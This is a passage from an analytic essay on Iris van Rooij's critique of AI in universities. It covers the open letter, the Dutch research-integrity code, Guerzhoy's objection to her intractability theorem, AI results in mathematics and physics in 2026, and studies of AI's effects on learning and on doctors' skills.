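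Both sides can be right about criticism, because academics can criticize a technology at length while their universities adopt it with little discussion. Schimmack's summary of the position paper describes one way this happens, in which companies bundle chatbots into Microsoft Office and so normalize their use without anyone's consent. Downes's complaint about Fodor is partly fair. An argument from 2000 can still be sound, but anyone who uses it has to explain why it applies to systems built two decades later.

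Downes also objects to the authors' strategy. They write that university values such as openness, sustainability and critical reflection should naturally constrain the use of AI. He agrees that these values need defending, but thinks that attacking AI instead of explicitly defending them helps the authors' opponents more than it helps the values. One could illustrate his point with a university that bans ChatGPT but still has overcrowded seminars and teachers with no time to comment on essays. Its students would not necessarily learn to think more critically.

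Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that they do defend the values directly. Their letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, names ecological sustainability, human dignity, data privacy and democracy among the values at stake, and asks for time and space for students to form their own opinions. The reading list for van Rooij's December 2026 workshop includes "Don't seek permission, center values" by Mark Dingemanse, another of the letter's senders. Still, two of the letter's five demands are to keep AI out of something, and a third is to stop promoting it. The letter makes no comparable request to the boards for smaller classes or more teaching time, which would also protect the kind of learning the senders describe.

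In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer criticize the idea of hype itself. Their essay is a general critique that names Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna but not van Rooij. They use the word much as van Rooij does, for exaggeration about what AI can do, so calling something hype is a technical claim. They argue that eliminating all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems, because the problems come from the political and economic projects that AI serves.

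Blix and Glimmer discuss three such projects: propaganda, surveillance and the lowering of wages. The US State Department has used AI to search social media for foreigners whose visas it might cancel. Such a system will flag the wrong people. Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors, which critics of hype would call a failure, help a government that wants to frighten people into silence, because nobody knows who will be next. Similarly, employers can use a chatbot that is cheaper and somewhat worse than their staff to threaten workers and keep wages down, much as cheap furniture took over the market even though it doesn't last as long.

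The wage argument also applies to universities. A board that wants to save money could replace some tutors with a chatbot even if everyone agreed the chatbot was worse, so showing that the company had exaggerated would not save the jobs.

This criticism applies to some of van Rooij's arguments but not others. Her best-known post has "hype" in its title, and the open letter says that AI products lack their advertised capacities and are useless to universities. Those claims weaken as the products improve. The letter's objections to industry funding, giving away data and students' loss of skills do not depend on the products being bad. A chatbot that wrote perfect essays would give students even less reason to practise. Van Rooij could therefore accept most of what Blix and Glimmer say and keep most of her demands, though she would have to rely less on the charge of exaggeration.

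Blix and Glimmer concede that correcting false claims remains important, and they admire many of the people who do it. But they also rely on a strong technical claim, that AI is "inherently unsuited" to telling bullshit from anything else. This claim about what the technology can't do has to be tested in the same way as the claims of the critics they want to correct.

### What universities and the integrity code did

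Radboud's public discussion in early 2023 was mostly about how to live with ChatGPT. Vox interviewed three scholars, who gave their own views rather than university policy, although Bransen was also academic leader of the university's Teaching and Learning Centre. Peeters knew van Rooij's position and cited her and Bender for the comparison of ChatGPT to a parrot. He also compared it to an uncle who talks at length at every birthday party about things he knows nothing about. But he did not think using ChatGPT was always plagiarism, since a student might only have brainstormed with it instead of with classmates.

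Bransen did not want an arms race between chatbots and detection software. He asked how someone who comes to university to learn critical thinking turns into someone who gets ahead by cheating, a concern close to that of the open letter. The university's lecture programme, Radboud Reflects, planned an evening with Peeters and Bransen at which the chatbot would take part in the discussion. The position paper later objected to treating AI systems as people, and inviting a chatbot to join a panel is a good example. Radboud has since given van Rooij's group a project, summer schools and press releases, but this support does not mean that the university has adopted the group's demands.

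The new Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity will affect researchers more directly. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) presented the final version on 20 October 2026, according to Vox's *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt “eigenheid en autonomie”* (2026). The code takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to researchers at universities, universities of applied sciences, academic hospitals and other research institutions. Standard 8, which van Rooij quotes, requires researchers to ensure that their use of technologies "aligns with the principles and standards set out in this Code".

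The 2025 draft was worded more strictly. One rule barred researchers from using technologies that "obstruct compliance" with the code, as translated in Erasmus Magazine's *New code of conduct for researchers*. That could be read as ruling out certain products altogether, whereas Standard 8 concerns how a researcher uses them. The final wording is a little closer to Schimmack's position here than the draft. Cursor's *New code of conduct for researchers* reports that the drafters wrote broadly on purpose, because the technology changes quickly and the rules should also cover systems that do not exist yet.

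The five principles that Guest and colleagues apply to AI in their position paper are also those of the draft code, and Vox reports that the core principles stayed the same in the revision. Researchers must be able to show how they reached their results. The draft also required sources to be known and checkable. A researcher who takes an idea from a chatbot and can't say where it came from could be in breach of such a rule even if nobody can prove plagiarism. The rule makes van Rooij's 2022 complaint easier to act on, because a committee would not have to find the original author.

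The code is still modest compared with the open letter, whose senders wanted boards to resist AI in university software. Under the code, institutions should publish clear guidelines on which technologies, including AI tools, researchers can use. The draft went somewhat further by also requiring institutions to ensure that researchers could avoid technologies that do not comply. A university that installed an office program with a chatbot nobody could switch off might have had trouble meeting that requirement.

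The senders asked boards to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. The draft required institutions to be open about who funds professorships, research projects and scientific infrastructure, so a university could keep an AI company's grant if it disclosed it. The two positions are closer on academic freedom. The draft required institutions to protect their researchers against improper pressure from inside and outside, and a researcher whose department insisted on an AI tool that breached the code could appeal to that duty.

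The draft code covers research and has no equivalent of the letter's ban on AI for student assignments. Teachers were to use the code to show students how to do honest research, but coursework could not lead to an integrity complaint. The drafters left coursework to each degree programme's teaching and examination rules.

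## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Much of the dispute between van Rooij and her critics depends on two factual questions: whether AI systems can do scholarly work at all, and whether people who use them learn less or lose skills they already had. Van Rooij bases her view of AI's abilities partly on a mathematical theorem, the most ambitious claim in her writings on the subject.

### The intractability theorem

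In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia has error-free records of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. They make these conditions generous on purpose, reasoning that if the task is too hard for Dr. Ingenia, it must be too hard for real engineers, who work with messy data from the internet.

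They call the task AI-by-Learning. A string of n zeros and ones encodes each situation s, so n measures how complex situations can get. A distribution D produces pairs of situations and human behaviours. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. From samples of D, Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, for which

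Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour a person might show. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better than that. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a modest probability of finding such a program, and this probability may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too fast.

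The theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³, where doubling n makes the work take eight times as long. No method solves an intractable problem that quickly, and the time needed typically grows more like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n increases by one.

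Sixty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether the other person is angry, can describe 2⁶⁰ different situations, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 36 years. With 90 features it would need 39 billion years. But the number of situations alone doesn't make learning hard. If the right behaviour depended only on whether it was raining, a learner could pick up the rule from a few examples and ignore the other features. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore needed a proof that the learning problem is hard.

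They start from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true.

Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. At least one of those programs would almost certainly beat chance if a perfect program exists, and none would if no program can beat chance. The method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so it cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the theorem rests on an unproven but widely believed assumption,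 related to P ≠ NP, that some problems have no fast method for finding their solutions even though those solutions are easy to check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will behave wrongly in a huge number of situations. They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because engineers who could make all the pieces and join them quickly would have a fast method for the whole. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

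### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto noticed that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a program can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Such a method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

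He shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task, recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics is the same, so the proof would make that task intractable too, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, chess players mostly follow the rules, which excludes most conceivable sequences of moves. A learning method with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit such structure. The network that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to natural images.

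One could reply that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the proof requires, because people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper because their working memory is small, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, the task is hard only because somebody has hidden that information.

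He also considers the proof's one restriction on D, which is that a program must be able to sample from it quickly. He says van Rooij treats this restriction as significant. The restriction excludes too little, because it still allows data from a cryptographic scrambling function, which nobody has shown to resemble anything people do.

Guerzhoy is right about the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn every pattern of a very broad kind, but they did not prove that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn. Computer scientists had known similar results since the 1980s. A revised version of Guerzhoy's objection has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in their later article without answering the objection.

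Guerzhoy's second argument, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), is less convincing. He observes that physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language. If producing such beings were intractable, he argues, either a basic assumption of computer science would be false or something extremely unlikely would have happened here. But evolution never had to copy an existing species' behaviour from samples, which is Dr. Ingenia's task. So van Rooij could accept that evolution produced human minds and still hold that learning from human data won't produce them.

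Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and its inevitability was the claim they most wanted to challenge. Their objection to companies that present AGI as certain therefore does not depend on the theorem.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

Radboud University's September 2025 press release on the position paper quotes the researchers, without naming a speaker, as saying that AI is "not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". "Qualitative" probably means "high-quality" here, as the Dutch word *kwalitatief* can. Even a correct theorem about human-like behaviour would not establish this broader claim, since a machine could be very unlike a person and still prove something new.

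Results from 2026 refute this statement. The clearest is the solution of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. With neighboring points one unit apart, a row of 100 points has 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 square grid has 180. Erdős found a way of using grids that does somewhat better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than his. More precisely, he conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

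In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Under Erdős's conjecture, the average number of unit-distance neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, but in the new arrangements it grows at least as fast as n^δ.

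Outside mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, Noga Alon of Princeton, believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and calls the solution "an outstanding achievement".

In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. It applied known tools where nobody had applied them before. Several experts also noted that a proof that Erdős was right would probably have taught mathematicians more than a counterexample. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the press release was right. Much good published mathematics applies known tools in new places, and a human who had found this proof would have had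 no trouble publishing it.

The result also does not seem to depend on one company's secret model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system that coordinates many AI agents, later worked on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with internet access switched off. Over 15 rounds, the agents kept a record of partial results, objections and failed attempts. They produced a 22-page draft that arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution.

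The evidence from physics covers more ordinary work. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) consists of 50 research-level problems written by physicists, with checkable answers, that had never appeared in print. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Examiners first marked some answers wrong that turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained mistakes.

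Taking away web search and background papers made little difference to the AI agents' accuracy. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents have memorised much of the literature. The answers were unpublished, so the agents cannot have memorised those, but they could do the calculations without looking up the methods. This gives some support to van Rooij's charge of automated plagiarism, since a user who copies such a solution may not know whom to cite.

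Other tests found weaker performance. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics and to work out what follows when the assumptions change. The models completely solved 49% to 68% of the derivation problems. Without tools, they solved 19% to 74% of the problems with changed assumptions. Most did better with tools but still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. Checking only the final answer can miss these flaws, so the near-perfect score on *TheoPhysEval* doesn't mean that a physicist could publish the working without reading it. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues noted that AI agents had not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics.

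The press release made a claim about what AI is able to do, and one good proof is enough to refute it. Van Rooij's side could have made a narrower claim, for example that most chatbot text submitted as scholarship in 2025 was poor and that its users often couldn't tell. The wrong definition on ScienceDirect fits that narrower claim.

The same successes do not settle the theorem, because it concerns behaviour across all the situations people face as those situations get more complex, and no finite set of solved problems can refute a claim about unlimited growth. Van Rooij and Guest also allow that AI may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Calculations with checkable answers fit that description. The disproof fits less well, because finding it took the kind of open-ended reasoning that is out of reach according to the 2024 paper. Still, a program can reason well without reasoning as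 people do. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who contributed to the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI systems can pursue unpromising routes for longer than mathematicians can without getting overwhelmed. This difference from human thinking is useful, but it is also a reason not to treat success in mathematics as proof of a human-like mind.

### AI that explains and AI that does the work

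As AI gets better at academic work, students can hand over more of it, so it matters more whether the open letter is right that AI use hinders learning. In November 2026, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* that a Stanford review found only 52 of 1,686 papers (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Simply comparing students who use chatbots with those who don't could make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect, because struggling students may use them more often.

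In those 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The senders' unqualified claim therefore goes further than the evidence. But their main worry, that students will hand in work without doing the thinking, is about the second use, which had worse results.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand students at Turkish high schools were assigned to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest had only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored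 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

This strongly supports van Rooij's view that good coursework can hide a lack of learning. The design of the software also matters, since the hints removed the harm. But the hints did not improve exam results, so a teacher who judged them by the practice scores would have badly overrated them.

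*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and Google DeepMind equates it with more than a year of typical progress. The result counts against any general claim that AI hinders learning. However, it comes from a company's study of its own product, the kind of research that the position paper warns about. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The stronger students gained most, so the tutor could widen the gap between them and their classmates.

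In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite at a US university. They compared sections of the same course, across 30 instructors, with and without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Of these studies, this one is closest to the open letter's subject, because the students were at university and the AI was part of the course.

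The university's result is also a problem for a simple rule that allows AI that explains and forbids AI that does the task, because a tutor is supposed to explain. Some students may have used the tutor to get answers, or studied less because help was always available, but the grades alone are not enough to tell which. One university's result doesn't show that every AI tutor is harmful, and the trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, suggests that supervision may matter. The result does support van Rooij's demand that universities stop building products into their courses on the assumption that they will help.

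### Skill loss among experienced doctors

Van Rooij's argument about expertise also depends on what happens to people who already have a skill. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software in late 2021. Doctors there then used it in some examinations but not in others.

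The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

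The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software, and a heavier workload or some other change in the later period could explain part of the fall. If the software caused it, the doctors got worse within months at something they had done thousands of times. In that case, universities couldn't rely on their current experts to keep catching a chatbot's mistakes, even before today's students replace them. But spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, whereas a historian checking a summary against its sources works slowly and can reread them. Scholars might therefore lose their skills more slowly, or in a different way.
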